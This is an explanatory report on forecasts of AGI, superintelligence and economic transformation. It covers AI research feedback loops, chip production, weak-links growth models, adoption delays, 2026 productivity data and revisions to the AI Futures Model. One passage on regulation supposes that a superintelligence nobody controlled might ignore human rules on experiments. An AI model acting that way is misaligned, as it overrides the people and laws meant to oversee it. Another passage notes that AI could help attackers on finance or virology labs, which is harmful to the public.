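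The case for a sustained feedback loop is nevertheless stronger in hardware research than in software. According to Todd, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip rose a millionfold. Investment therefore doubled about four times and computing power about twenty times, or nearly five doublings of computing power for each doubling of investment. (Todd writes that each doubling of investment brought a fivefold increase, but his own figures imply about 27-fold.) Forethought also gives a ratio of about five, for all spending on hardware research. It thinks the ratio would be lower if the amount of thinking increased without more laboratories and equipment.

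The remaining gains may also be smaller than past returns suggest. Forethought estimates that today's kind of chip could improve only about 100-fold more. A total millionfold gain might be possible near Landauer's limit, the minimum energy an ordinary computer must use to erase one bit of information, but that gain would require fundamentally different technology.

### More factories and robots

The other way is the chip-production loop, in which robots mine the materials, build the chip factories and run them. The factories make more chips, which companies use to develop better AI, and that AI designs better robots. This loop has the longest delay because a chip factory takes years to build. Forethought expects it to start last, since it needs AI that can handle every kind of physical work, and robotics has advanced slowly.

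The table gives Forethought's estimates for each loop. The third column shows the chance that the loop would speed up by itself once AI did all the work, leaving aside regulation and war. Forethought calls the numbers very rough.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance of speeding up by itself | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months, to train a model | 50% | About a trillionfold |
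| Chip technology | Many months, to adapt factories and print chips | 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Years, to build factories | 80% | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

Capturing all the sun's energy would multiply the last figure by another billion. The loops can run together, so Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology combined and 90% for all three loops. The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate because it depends least on new ideas. Twice as many robots can build about twice as many robots and factories, so any improvement in the robots would make the loop accelerate.

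Economists call the first part of this constant returns to scale. It doesn't cause explosive growth today because companies can double their factories but not the number of workers. Robots would remove that limit. Todd cites work by Epoch AI implying that a general-purpose robot costing less than $10,000 could raise economic growth to 30% a year. He suggests that the world's car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, could be converted to produce between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year. Trammell and Korinek, two economists who reviewed research on full automation, conclude that machines able to reproduce themselves would be enough to raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research alone might not be.

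Robots would also keep the investment loop going by giving AI physical work that customers would pay for. Todd imagines a world with so much AI that everyone already has the equivalent of 100 PhDs checking every small decision. Without physical work for AI to do, another chip would then earn less than it cost, and companies would stop buying more.

These delays could shrink. Forethought points out that fruit flies double their numbers in days, and each new fly has a brain, so no general law of nature makes copying a computer slow. But fruit-fly brains can't run arbitrary programs, and the first robot-built chip factory would still depend on the machines and suppliers that exist when work on it starts.

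This limits how much AGI's earnings could affect the gap to superintelligence. If the gap is only a year or two, a factory funded by AGI's revenue would open too late to shorten it. AGI's owners could outbid other users for existing chips, but most of the chips they could buy would come from factories already running or under construction before AGI arrived. So if the gap is brief, today's spending could shorten it more than any boom that follows AGI.

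### Software and hardware research together

Two loops that would each fade on their own might accelerate together, because better chips help software research and better software helps chip research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of this. Like Jones's equation, the model assumes that ideas get harder to find. But it has several sectors, each with its own research, and research and automation in one sector make research in the others more productive.

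In this model, automation works through two channels. One is technological, as when faster chips let AI researchers do more. The other is economic, because higher output pays for more research. Davidson and colleagues show that growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the two channels together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

A much simpler example with only software and hardware shows how the channels add up. Suppose the AI research workforce doubles. Its contribution to software research then produces some number of doublings in software efficiency, its contribution to hardware research produces some number of doublings in chip performance, and its earnings pay for some number of doublings in the quantity of chips. Each of these enlarges the AI workforce again. The process accelerates if they add up to more than the one doubling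 it began with:

(AI's share of software research × software r) + (AI's share of hardware research × hardware r) + m > 1

Here r is the returns to research effort in each field, and m is the number of doublings in the quantity of chips that the extra earnings pay for.

Suppose software r is 0.8, too low for the software loop to accelerate alone, and hardware r is 5, as past spending suggests. If AI does all the software research and 5% of the hardware research, the first two terms are 0.8 and 0.25. Their sum is 1.05, so the process accelerates even if m is zero. The next table shows how much hardware research AI would have to do for other values.

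| Software r | Share of hardware research needed if hardware r is 5 | Share needed if hardware r is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 6% | 15% |
| 0.4 | 12% | 30% |

Ho and Whitfill's lowest central estimate is 1.2. If a fixed supply of computing power cut that to a third, it would be 0.4, close to the value in the lowest row. Even then, AI would have to do less than a third of hardware research to make up for it.

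Davidson and colleagues' simulation, fitted to trends in AI progress, gives a similar result. If AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, growth in the model becomes infinite within six years. Real growth can't become infinite, but the simulation suggests that a small amount of automation outside software could turn a feedback loop that fades into one that accelerates.

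The simple formula leaves out how work that AI can't do limits growth. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks quickly enough. Chan and colleagues accept this in principle but point out that nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they will slow progress. Physical experiments in chip research are an obvious candidate for a task that will stay difficult.

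It is also uncertain how many researchers can usefully work at once. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that standard growth models don't limit this number. Acceleration can also take a long time to arrive when the sum is only slightly above 1. At 1.05, the process gains very little with each round, and every hardware improvement has to wait for factories to make new chips.

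### Two paths to superintelligence

Which milestone comes first depends heavily on whether the software loop can reach superintelligence with the chips that exist when it starts. Todd describes two camps that disagree about this.

The first camp expects AI to become very good at programming and AI research while it is still unable to do most jobs. Inside a data centre, the software loop produces hundreds of millions of smarter-than-human AIs in less than a year, while daily life hardly changes. These AIs then speed up chip production, robotics and science, so transformative AI arrives last. On this path, the economy contributes to superintelligence mainly through the chips that companies bought beforehand.

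The second camp thinks the software loop will stall, perhaps for lack of computing power for experiments. AI would then have to earn the money for more chips by doing useful work, and superintelligence couldn't arrive until those chips were available. Epoch AI's GATE model of AI and the economy simulates how this might happen. It starts when AI can do 10% of economically important tasks, well short of AGI, and companies reinvest what AI earns. Todd reports that with the default settings, world output doubles within five years, by which time it is growing by 20% a year. After 15 years, output is 30 times larger and there are 500 billion AI workers.

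Growth of 20% a year would be a bigger change than the Industrial Revolution, which raised growth from perhaps 0.1% to over 1% a year. On the second path, AI could therefore count as transformative years before anyone built a superintelligence, and possibly before AGI. But this path depends on customers buying enormous amounts of AI's work, so slow adoption by firms would delay superintelligence as well as economic change. On the first path, slow adoption would delay only the economic change.

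The paths can also combine. In Forethought's "bumpy" scenario, a fast software explosion fades after effective compute has risen about 1,000-fold, and further progress then depends on hardware. If superintelligence needed only a 1,000-fold gain over AGI, it would arrive during the fast part. If it needed 10,000-fold, better chips and larger investment would have to supply the last tenfold, which would take about 1.7 years at the present combined rate of 3.75-fold a year. If it needed a millionfold, the wait would be more than five years. A modest difference in the gain required could therefore determine whether the economy changes before superintelligence arrives.

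Forethought's other two scenarios are "gradual" and "rapid". In the gradual one, the software and chip-technology loops are too weak to accelerate, so progress starts at about its 2020–2024 pace and speeds up only as robots build more factories. In the rapid one, software alone raises effective compute at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI invents ways to shorten the delays in making chips. Hardware improvements then start driving progress before it has noticeably slowed.

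Todd thinks a software loop is more likely than not, though he is unsure how far it would go. He also considers it quite likely that progress will slow after 2028, as companies find it harder to add computing power. AI would still lack skills such as long-term planning, but it would earn enough to keep investment going until researchers overcame the last obstacles in the 2030s. The software loop would start then, when the world had more robots and chips than it does today. In that case, the economy could change visibly for years before AGI, and superintelligence could still follow AGI quickly.

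A collapse in AI investment before AGI would probably delay every milestone. If the collapse came just after AGI, a software loop that was already accelerating could continue on its owner's existing chips, provided the owner could still pay to run them. Without such a loop, superintelligence would have to wait until investors were willing to pay for more chips.

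## Why economic change could come after superhuman ability, or before it

If a company built a superintelligence tomorrow, most of the economy would at first carry on as before. Firms would have to reorganise to use it, regulators would have to approve some of its work, and many physical tasks would have to wait for robots. Because of these delays, transformative AI could arrive years or even decades after superintelligence. But firms are adopting AI that falls well short of AGI, and if enough of them use it, it could transform the economy before AGI or superintelligence arrives.

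### From a new method to a changed economy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the case for a long delay in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because a discovery has to pass through four stages before it has much effect:

1. **Invention:** researchers find a new method, such as the large language model.
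2. **Innovation:** companies turn the method into products.
3. **Adoption:** people and firms decide to use the products.
4. **Diffusion:** use spreads, and organisations, laws and habits change to suit it.

Faster AI research speeds up only the first stage, so Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast.

Their main historical evidence is Paul David's study of electrification. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their factories around production lines. They also had to change how they organised, hired and trained workers, which they learned to do by trial and error across many industries.

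Self-driving cars show a similar delay at the innovation stage. AlphaZero mastered chess in only a few hours of self-play. Self-driving cars also improved through a feedback loop, in which better technology let them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. But that loop took more than two decades, because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last.

Products can also fail in ways that tests don't reveal. Epic, a medical software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help warn a doctor who hasn't noticed the problem. Failures like this are a good reason for hospitals to adopt new AI slowly.

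People can also have access to AI without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but workers used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose a reasoning model on any given day, almost a year after those models came out. These figures are old, and AI companies' sales have since grown enormously. But in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues still found that most American firms used AI lightly or not at all.

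An obvious weakness of the comparison with electricity is that an advanced AI, unlike an electric motor, could plan the factory's new layout, write the software and teach the staff. Entrepreneurs could also build new companies around AI instead of waiting for old ones to change. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the original essay, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies.

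Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, so improving their design can't remove those limits. They admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

### Weak links in production

Output might rise surprisingly little even if every firm adopted AI at once, according to Charles Jones, the economist whose growth equation underlies most models of the software feedback loop. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat production as a set of tasks, all of them essential. An unlimited supply of one task can't make up for a shortage of another, just as an airline with perfect booking software still needs aircraft and crews. The scarcest tasks, which they call weak links, therefore limit total output.

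Suppose machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. Jones and Tonetti show that:

new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here s is the automated tasks' share of the economy's costs. Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3, which makes it hard for one task to replace another. The table shows how many times larger the economy would become in three cases under their formula.

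| Tasks at which machines become infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Everything except 5% of costs | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti define cognitive work as anything a remote worker could do with a computer. With σ at 0.3, even AI that was infinitely productive at this work would make the economy only 19% larger, about as much as nine years of growth at 2%. The AI Futures Project's test for AGI covers 95% of remote jobs, so a company could build AI that passes it without coming close to transforming the economy.

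The formula assumes that displaced office workers stay idle. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and doubled the labour there, the economy would be about 48% larger instead of 19%. The result depends even more on σ. If σ were 0.75, automating cognitive work would more than triple output even if no one changed jobs.

Jones and Tonetti support their model with US data going back to 1950. They estimate that if businesses had automated no new tasks after that year, their productivity would have grown 87% less, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. Improving machines at a fixed set of tasks soon stops helping much, because the other tasks hold output back.

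This evidence depends on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one over time. For private business as a whole, they conclude that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

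In their forecasts, automation helps researchers find new ideas, which lead to more automation. If machines throughout the economy keep improving at their historical pace, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If all machines instead improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite by about 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. The numbers are preliminary, but only the second forecast amounts to a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution.

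Growth figures may be of little use for predicting what happens in the long run. In the slower forecast, Jones and Tonetti compare an economy that eventually automates every task with one that never automates 3% of tasks. Growth explodes in the first and eventually falls to a low rate in the second, but the two are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

### Replies to the weak-links argument

In the Jones and Tonetti model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that companies would direct their research at the bottlenecks, where a solution would earn the most. Coey also points out that the model treats ideas about AI like any other ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves itself. It also leaves out digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce.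 These criticisms are fair, but Coey accepts that suggesting changes to a model is much easier than building a better one, so nobody yet knows how much these changes would alter the forecast.

*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes the simpler objection that σ stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links. Its author expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and the economy to be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040. Some of Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that might resist automation, such as caring for a confused dementia patient overnight, may not be necessary for growth.

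Jones and Tonetti would agree with part of this, since growth in their model explodes once machines can do everything. The disagreement is mainly about when that will happen. The forecast of capable robots by 2030 assumes that the rapid progress METR has measured on computer tasks will carry over to physical ones, and there is much less evidence for that. If that progress doesn't carry over, a superintelligence could arrive well before the robots it would need to transform the economy.

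### A brilliant graduate without experience

A new superintelligence may be unable to do some jobs, even ones that involve no physical work. Ord told 80,000 Hours that an AI fresh from training in a data centre might resemble an extraordinarily bright new graduate. Employers would all want to hire it, but for an entry-level job. A company like Apple wouldn't make even the cleverest 21-year-old its chief executive, because the job takes relationships, trust and knowledge of the company's culture. Ord guesses that after joining a company, an AI might need from six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job.

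Copies could shorten this by pooling what they learn. If a thousand copies each spent a year at a different company, together they would gain a thousand years of experience. They could also practise in simulations or study records of how people work. These methods should be enough for situations that come up often, such as an unhappy client or a late delivery. They would help less with rare events, because a thousand copies that work through the same recession have still seen only one. Ord adds that AI will itself create conditions that have never existed, so past cases may be a poor guide.

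Employers might come to trust an AI faster than they would a person. If one copy does a job well for a year, other employers have some reason to trust identical copies. But a serious mistake by one copy would also count against all of them.

An AI that can't do most senior jobs isn't yet a superintelligence by the usual definition, so the time it spends gaining experience would come before superintelligence rather than after it. Economic change would arrive on the same date, but sooner after superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's test already limits this kind of delay because it allows the AI only three months to prepare. An AI that needed years of experience for many remote jobs would fail.

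### Whether a superintelligence could remove the delays

A superintelligence could partly get around these obstacles, because thinking takes up much of the time that large changes now need. But Chan and colleagues warn that even generally superhuman AI may not speed up technology much, because it takes time to run experiments, set up supplies of specialised materials and comply with regulations. The table shows what better thinking could do about each delay and what would still take time.

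| Cause of delay | What a superintelligence could do | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Reorganising firms | Design the new way of working and write the software | Staff have to accept the changes and learn new roles |
| Unwritten knowledge | Learn from fewer examples | Firms have to let the AI watch and ask questions |
| Experiments | Choose better ones and need fewer of them | Diseases, crops and materials change at their own pace |
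| Official approval | Prepare the evidence and find problems early | Officials and legislators have to decide |
| Machines and materials | Design machines that are easier to make | Suppliers have to mine, build and deliver |

Suppose it takes twelve years to transform an industry, with five years of planning and design followed by seven of testing, approval and construction. Doing the planning and design a thousand times faster would save almost all of the five years but none of the seven. A superintelligence could also shorten the last seven years by designing a product that needs fewer tests or that existing factories can make. So its quality of thought would matter more than its speed, and nobody can say in advance how many such shortcuts exist.

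Some of the remaining delays depend on what people allow. Narayanan and Kapoor think societies shouldn't let AI developers rapidly expand experiments on people or organisations, such as tests of drugs or economic policies. A government that feared falling behind a rival might relax its rules, and a superintelligence that nobody controlled might ignore them. Rules could therefore delay change by many years or hardly at all, whereas building a factory takes time regardless of the law.

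A deeper disagreement concerns where AI gets its abilities. As *Lab vs. Life* points out, in AI 2027 a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to come from repeated exchanges between research and real-world use. They argue that each industry, and sometimes each organisation, would have to go through this process separately, partly because firms won't share sensitive data.

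If they are right, slow adoption would hold back AI's abilities as well as its effects. AI would have to work throughout the economy to learn what it needed, so a general superintelligence couldn't appear long before the economy changed. Slow adoption would delay both milestones without necessarily widening the gap between them.

### How AI below AGI could transform the economy first

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the economy could even be transformed without AGI. They expect AI to become far more advanced than it was in 2025 and people's jobs to consist increasingly of controlling it. When machines take over a task, its price falls and people move to work that machines can't yet do. AI would therefore keep falling short of AGI, if AGI means being able to perform every economically valuable task. Over several decades, the effects of AI could still be as large as those of the Industrial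 Revolution.

Wide use of simple AI tools wouldn't be enough to transform the economy. The 2024 figures that Narayanan and Kapoor cite imply that AI made workers about 25% more productive in the hours when they used it. If people got the same benefit in every working hour, output would rise once by 25%, equivalent to about eleven years of growth at 2%. Today's AI can save much more time on some tasks, but if the tasks it speeds up less limit total output, the whole economy will gain less than those tasks do.

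Automated research could have a larger effect, because a steady supply of new ideas would keep raising growth. This might happen without AGI. In Jones and Tonetti's faster forecast, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 because machines keep improving and taking over more tasks, while people still do the rest.

But research has weak links too. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers can invert a matrix, a common step in scientific calculations, at enormous speed, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones thinks growth won't accelerate until AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links. An AI that had done this would already be close to AGI, and it would also need robots for the physical tasks. The more these weak links hold back growth, the less likely the economy is to be transformed before AGI. Even if AI did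 automate research early, its inventions would still have to go through innovation, adoption and diffusion.

AI could cause great harm with much less general ability. Jones points out that weak links make damage easier, because breaking one link can disable the whole chain. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering could help someone attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could help design both, but a virus copies itself and spreads, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to patients one at a time. A catastrophe is one of the faster ways AI could transform the world before AGI arrives.

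### Productivity and jobs in 2026

American productivity figures show no transformation so far. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour outside farming was 2.4% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is close to the average growth since 1947 of 2.2% a year.

Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% a year over the previous twelve years. But Carollo and colleagues think the faster growth probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They judge AI's effect on national productivity to be small so far.

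Growth during the third quarter itself was much faster, at an annual rate of 4.9%, the highest since 2020. That could be the start of an acceleration, but one quarter is weak evidence. The bureau's first estimate was 3.6%, and manufacturing productivity fell during the same quarter.

AI's effects may be easier to see in particular industries. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity growth at information companies has been well above its usual rate since generative AI appeared, and well above the rate for the whole economy. Weak links would produce rapid gains where AI is most useful and little change in the total. The early stage of a broader acceleration would look the same if information companies are the first to adopt AI. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found that executives now talk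 about AI more often when they discuss productivity with investors. However, AI's effects aren't clear in the national data.

The evidence on jobs is similar. Carollo and colleagues describe AI's effects on the labour market as small and somewhat mixed. They see signs that it is affecting people early in their careers and a few narrow occupations, but expect most of the change to come later. Total hours worked outside farming rose by 0.2% in the year to the third quarter, while output rose by 2.6%.

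Workers' share of what businesses produce also fell to 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947. Automation could cause such a fall, but AI can't have caused most of this one. In Jones and Tonetti's figures for private business, capital owners' share of income had already risen from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, when generative AI had only just become widely available.

For now, the clearest economic effects come from the data-centre boom, not from the use of AI. Carollo and colleagues find that price increases for goods such as memory chips and software have been large enough to raise overall inflation. They did most of their analysis in June 2026, so it doesn't cover the stronger models that companies have released since. Even a rapid improvement in those models might take time to appear in the productivity figures. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026)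 notes that frictions also slowed the gains from past technological revolutions.

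## What forecasts and surveys say about the gaps

Economic statistics can't yet show how long AI's effects will lag behind its abilities, so any estimate of the gaps has to come from forecasts. Most forecasters publish a date for each milestone but don't estimate the gap between them. Subtracting one date from the other can give an answer that is wrong by more than a decade.

### Why subtracting medians can mislead

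A median date is one that the forecaster thinks a milestone is as likely to arrive before as after. Suppose someone considers three futures equally likely:

| Future | AGI | Superintelligence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 2029 | 1 year |
| B | 2032 | 2050 | 18 years |
| C | 2045 | 2046 | 1 year |

The median date is 2032 for AGI and 2046 for superintelligence, a difference of 14 years. But the median gap is one year, because the gap is one year in two of the three futures. None of the futures has a 14-year gap. That figure comes from subtracting the AGI date in future B from the superintelligence date in future C.

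The difference between the median dates can also understate the median gap. Suppose AGI and superintelligence arrive in 2027 and 2037, in 2036 and 2050, or in 2037 and 2038. The median dates, 2036 and 2038, are two years apart, but the median gap is ten years.

Means don't have this problem, because the difference between two mean dates always equals the mean gap (six years and eight months in the first example). But forecasters rarely give means, since a small chance that a milestone takes centuries would dominate the result. A better method is to ask people about the gap directly, or to simulate both milestones in the same imagined future.

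### Two surveys and an early model

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI specialists to assume that AI would one day do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They then asked how soon after that machines would greatly surpass every human at most professions. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that this would happen within two years and a 75% chance within 30 years. Among respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors, the medians were 5% and 50%. Most respondents thought a gap of a year or two was unlikely. Several forecasters now expect a gap that short, but the survey respondents answered before language models existed in anything like their present form.

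Later surveys are harder to use. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that were better at every task could do every occupation too, and the 69-year difference shouldn't be read as a gap between two milestones. The AI Futures Project says the answers also depended heavily on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or for the year that matched a given probability. It concludes that most experts haven't thought much about forecasting AGI.

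Davidson (2023) modeled how long it would take to go from AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them. In the model, AI takes over more software and hardware research as effective compute rises, which makes effective compute rise faster. Davidson thought there was about a 50% chance that going from 20% to all tasks would take less than three years, and about a 25% chance that it would take less than one.

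That crossing ends roughly at AGI, so Davidson's estimate is more relevant to the gap between AI's early economic effects and AGI than to the gap between AGI and superintelligence. His original settings put AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed, and the AI Futures Project reports that updating the model moves its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. This faster progress should also shorten the crossing.

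### How the AI Futures Model turns automation into gaps

The AI Futures Model simulates thousands of futures, each with its own date for every milestone. Its authors can therefore measure the gap within each future, which avoids the problem with medians. They divide the path to superintelligence into three stages:

1. **Up to an Automated Coder:** AI takes over more and more coding, so researchers can set up experiments faster.
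2. **From Automated Coder to Superhuman AI Researcher:** AI acquires "research taste", which is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. This takes less time if AI's taste is already good when it masters coding, if the taste improves quickly, or if automated coding speeds up research a lot.
3. **From Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence:** AI does all the research and improves itself. By this stage better coding hardly helps, because the company doesn't have enough chips to run all the experiments it could write.

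The length of the last stage depends mainly on whether AI's improvements in taste come faster and faster. The authors measure progress by how much AI multiplies the speed of software research, and compare the time each doubling takes with the time the previous one took:

time for the next doubling = b × time for the last doubling

Three estimates determine b: how much more valuable a top researcher's experiments are than a median researcher's, how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If b is below 1, AI progress could keep accelerating through better taste alone, without more chips or better coding.

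Suppose superintelligence is five doublings away, the first takes four months, and each later one takes b times as long as the one before. With b at 0.7, roughly its value in the group's earlier model for *AI 2027*, the five doublings take 11 months. With b at 1.2, the median in the December 2025 version of the new model, they take two and a half years. The group is very uncertain about b. It was below 1 in 38% of their simulations, and in 17% it was no higher than in the earlier model.

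In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the authors, also published direct forecasts of the gap. With his settings, AI went from Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year in 26% of simulations, and in under three years in 43%. He raised these figures to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips. His forecast therefore gives a 40% chance of a gap longer than three years.

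In the model, the gaps tend to be shorter when the milestones come early, because settings that make automation powerful before it is complete also make it powerful afterwards. Among simulations that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% had a lower b than the earlier model, compared with 17% of all simulations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, isn't sure this pattern is right. He suggests that if AGI comes late, companies will have built up so many chips by then that superintelligence could follow extremely fast, as in Future C in the example above.

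*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes later changes to the model that make very short gaps less likely. Since August 2026, the model has simulated the training that a company needs before it can use an improvement. Brendan Halstead also adjusted the gap between Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI by hand. He capped it at two, five or ten years in three-quarters of his simulated futures, to allow for AI's help with making chips. He set a minimum of six months in a quarter of them, in case real research has delays that the model omits. These corrections are sensible, but the numbers are guesses, and they strongly affect how often the model produces a very short or very long gap.

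### From *AI 2027* to the summer of 2026

The group's best-known forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a scenario in which AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence within a single year. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose 2027 because they thought it the most likely year, though their median dates were later. *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading the scenario as a fast one, at about the 80th percentile for speed.

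Kokotajlo's median dates have moved in both directions since then.

| When he made the forecast | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | During 2027 |

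The dates moved later in December 2025 mostly because the forecasters changed their model, not because AI had fallen short of their expectations. With Lifland's settings, the new model's date for a superhuman coder was about five years later than the old model's. About two of those years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it fully automated coding. The old model had left out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and a bug had exaggerated how much partly capable AI would help. Other changes, such as accounting for the chips that experiments need, added the remaining three years.

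In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the group's scenario. They later raised this figure to about 75%. At 65%, getting from full coding automation to superintelligence would take from late 2027 to mid-2029. A slower pace therefore delays the first milestone and also lengthens the gap, in this case from one year to about a year and a half.

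By April the forecasts were getting shorter again, because AI had improved at long coding tasks faster than the AI Futures Project expected. Kokotajlo now thought the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. He also lowered the task length an Automated Coder would need to handle from three years to one.

In August the authors added two other ways of dating the Automated Coder. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, which is labour uplift for programmers alone. It assumes that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

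months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo guessed that the uplift was 2, that it would need to reach 20, and that the doubling time was five months. The formula gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which put the Automated Coder in May 2028. All three methods gave similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. However, he chose the inputs for all three, which weakens the agreement as evidence, and the authors admit they may have been biased towards confirming their existing views.

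They still disagreed about how late an Automated Coder might arrive. Kokotajlo thought there was a 90% chance of one by April 2030, Halstead by 2050, and Lifland by 2070.

### The November 2026 update

Less than three months later, METR published its report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used the report's estimates to conclude that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, the increase is 0.9, and AI's 80% share of that is about 0.7.

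*AI 2027* reaches this speed in about April 2027, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). By this measure, AI is now about five months ahead of the scenario, though it had seemed to be falling behind.

All the authors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development much. They give Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. If both arrive in 2027, the gap between them will be less than a year, so the authors must think a gap that short is fairly likely.

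They dated the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Median or projected date |
|---|---|
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's uplift per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
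| Extend the uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |

Several of the simpler methods leave out further acceleration from automation, which could make their dates too late. The method based on staff reports could be too optimistic, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

The February date deserves the least weight. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration this large by November, so keeping only the simulations that match it relies on a few unusual ones. It also treats the 1.7 estimate as exact, although METR wouldn't have been surprised if the total speedup were as low as 1.3. When a noisy measurement is far above a model's prediction, the true value is probably between the two. The date also moves later in the forecasters' own check, which requires the simulations to match a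 1.2-fold acceleration in May as well.

### Why the model missed the acceleration

Lifland and colleagues looked for mistakes in the model's settings and structure, but they call the analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. One of their leading candidates is how the model handles AI coding just short of the Automated Coder milestone. That would fit the model's history, because the December 2025 version had deliberately reduced the benefit of AI that could do most coding but not all of it.

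The model may also have underestimated AI's research taste. In the simulations that match the 1.7-fold acceleration, AI typically had the taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. There was already some evidence for this in August, when Halstead noted preliminary results from P-Zero Research, a group that tests AI's research judgement. In those results, Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts on questions with checkable answers. If this explanation is right, the gap between Automated Coder and Superhuman AI Researcher will be shorter than the authors thought, because AI will have less to learn once it masters coding.

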